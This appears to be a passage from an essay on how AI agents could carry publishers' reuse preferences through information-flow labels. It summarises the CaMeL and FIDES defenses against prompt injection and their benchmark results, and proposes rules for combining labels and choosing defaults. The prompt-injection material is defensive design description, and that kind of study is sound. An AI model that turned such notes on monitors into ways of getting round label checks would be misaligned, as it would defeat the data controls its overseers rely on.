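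*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads retrieved text but can't use any tools. As the program runs, an interpreter records the sources of each value and who may receive it. Before the agent sends an email or writes to a file, the interpreter checks these records against a policy and can stop the action.

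*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trustworthy and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. For example, if one document is open to Ann and Bob and another to Bob and Carla, the agent may send a summary of both only to Bob. FIDES can also keep untrusted text in a variable that the planning model doesn't see, so the untrusted label doesn't spread to everything the agent does afterwards.

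The designers of both systems wanted to stop prompt injections and leaks of private data, not to enforce publishers' preferences. But the same bookkeeping could carry a preference. Suppose the briefing has three sources, and the second agent wants to publish it:

| Data | May an agent publish text derived from it? |
|---|---|
| Newspaper article | Disallowed |
| City's press release | Allowed |
| Local blog post | Unknown |
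| Summary of the press release and the blog post | Unknown |
| Summary of all three | Disallowed |

The IETF draft's combining rule would make the fourth row "allowed". It ranks "allowed" above "unknown" because it combines statements about a single work, but the press release and the blog post are different works. The city's permission doesn't cover the blogger's text, and the blogger stated no preference, so the summary must stay "unknown". Derived data should be "disallowed" if any source is disallowed, "unknown" if none is disallowed but at least one is unknown, and "allowed" only if every source is allowed.

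Agents with such protection complete fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel bookings, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. These figures reflect only the effect of security policies, and nobody tested how enforcing publishers' preferences as well would affect task completion.

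That extra cost could be high if agents combine many sources. Suppose 5% of pages disallow publication and each briefing draws on 30 randomly chosen pages. The chance that none of them objects is:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

The system would then block about 79% of briefings, most of them because of one or two pages. An agent can avoid much of this by summarising each page separately and combining only the summaries it may publish, so that it loses a few sources instead of the whole briefing. It has to do this from the start, because once a model has read all 30 pages together, the software can't tell which of them shaped a particular sentence.

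Labels can also be stricter than the law. The newsletter may legally report the 7 to 4 vote because it is a fact, even if the newspaper objects to republication. An automatically calculated label would still mark that sentence "disallowed". Somebody must be able to override the label, and the system should record who did so and why. Otherwise, overrides will become a routine way to remove inconvenient preferences.

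### When the preference is unknown

CaMeL and FIDES can preserve a label only if they receive one. If the search service returns no preferences, every source in the briefing and every summary starts as "unknown", and the agent's developer has to choose a default.

When content arrives without a stated preference, the simplest default is for the agent to use it. Many website owners want people to find and use what they publish, and an agent that stopped at every page without a stated preference would be almost useless for research. But the preference may be missing only because an intermediary dropped it, as happened to the newspaper's.

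The opposite default is to require permission, as Newton-Rex wants for training. Requiring it for agents would give search services a reason to pass permissions on, since text without a stated permission would be worth less. But the requirement seems excessive for an agent that only reads a page to answer its user's question.

A third approach is to ask the user. This makes sense before publication, when a person may be legally responsible for the result. But the user usually knows less about the newspaper's terms than the agent could find out, and people who see the same question thirty times a week will start clicking "yes" without reading it. Asking is useful only if the agent has already looked for the terms and can show the user what it found.

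The most reasonable standard is for an agent to match its effort to how it plans to use the content. To answer one person's question, it can use a page with no stated preference and give the address. If it saves a summary, it should also save the address and date. Before it publishes the text or passes it on as training data, it should check the source's robots.txt, the page's header and any notice on the page. For 30 sources, this takes at most 60 requests, which use negligible computing resources compared with running the model. Reading a site's terms takes more work and interpretation, so it is fair to expect this mainly of companies that often reuse the same source.

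The agent should also distinguish between "not checked" and "checked, nothing found". The draft vocabulary counts both as "unknown", but a second agent should treat them differently. It still has a reason to look if the first agent didn't check, but it can reasonably rely on a recent check that found nothing.

A check before publication comes late, because the first agent has already read the article and the search service has already sold it. If the newspaper objects to any use in AI answers, the agent can't undo that use. It can still leave the article out of the newsletter and record the objection so that next week's run doesn't use the newspaper again.
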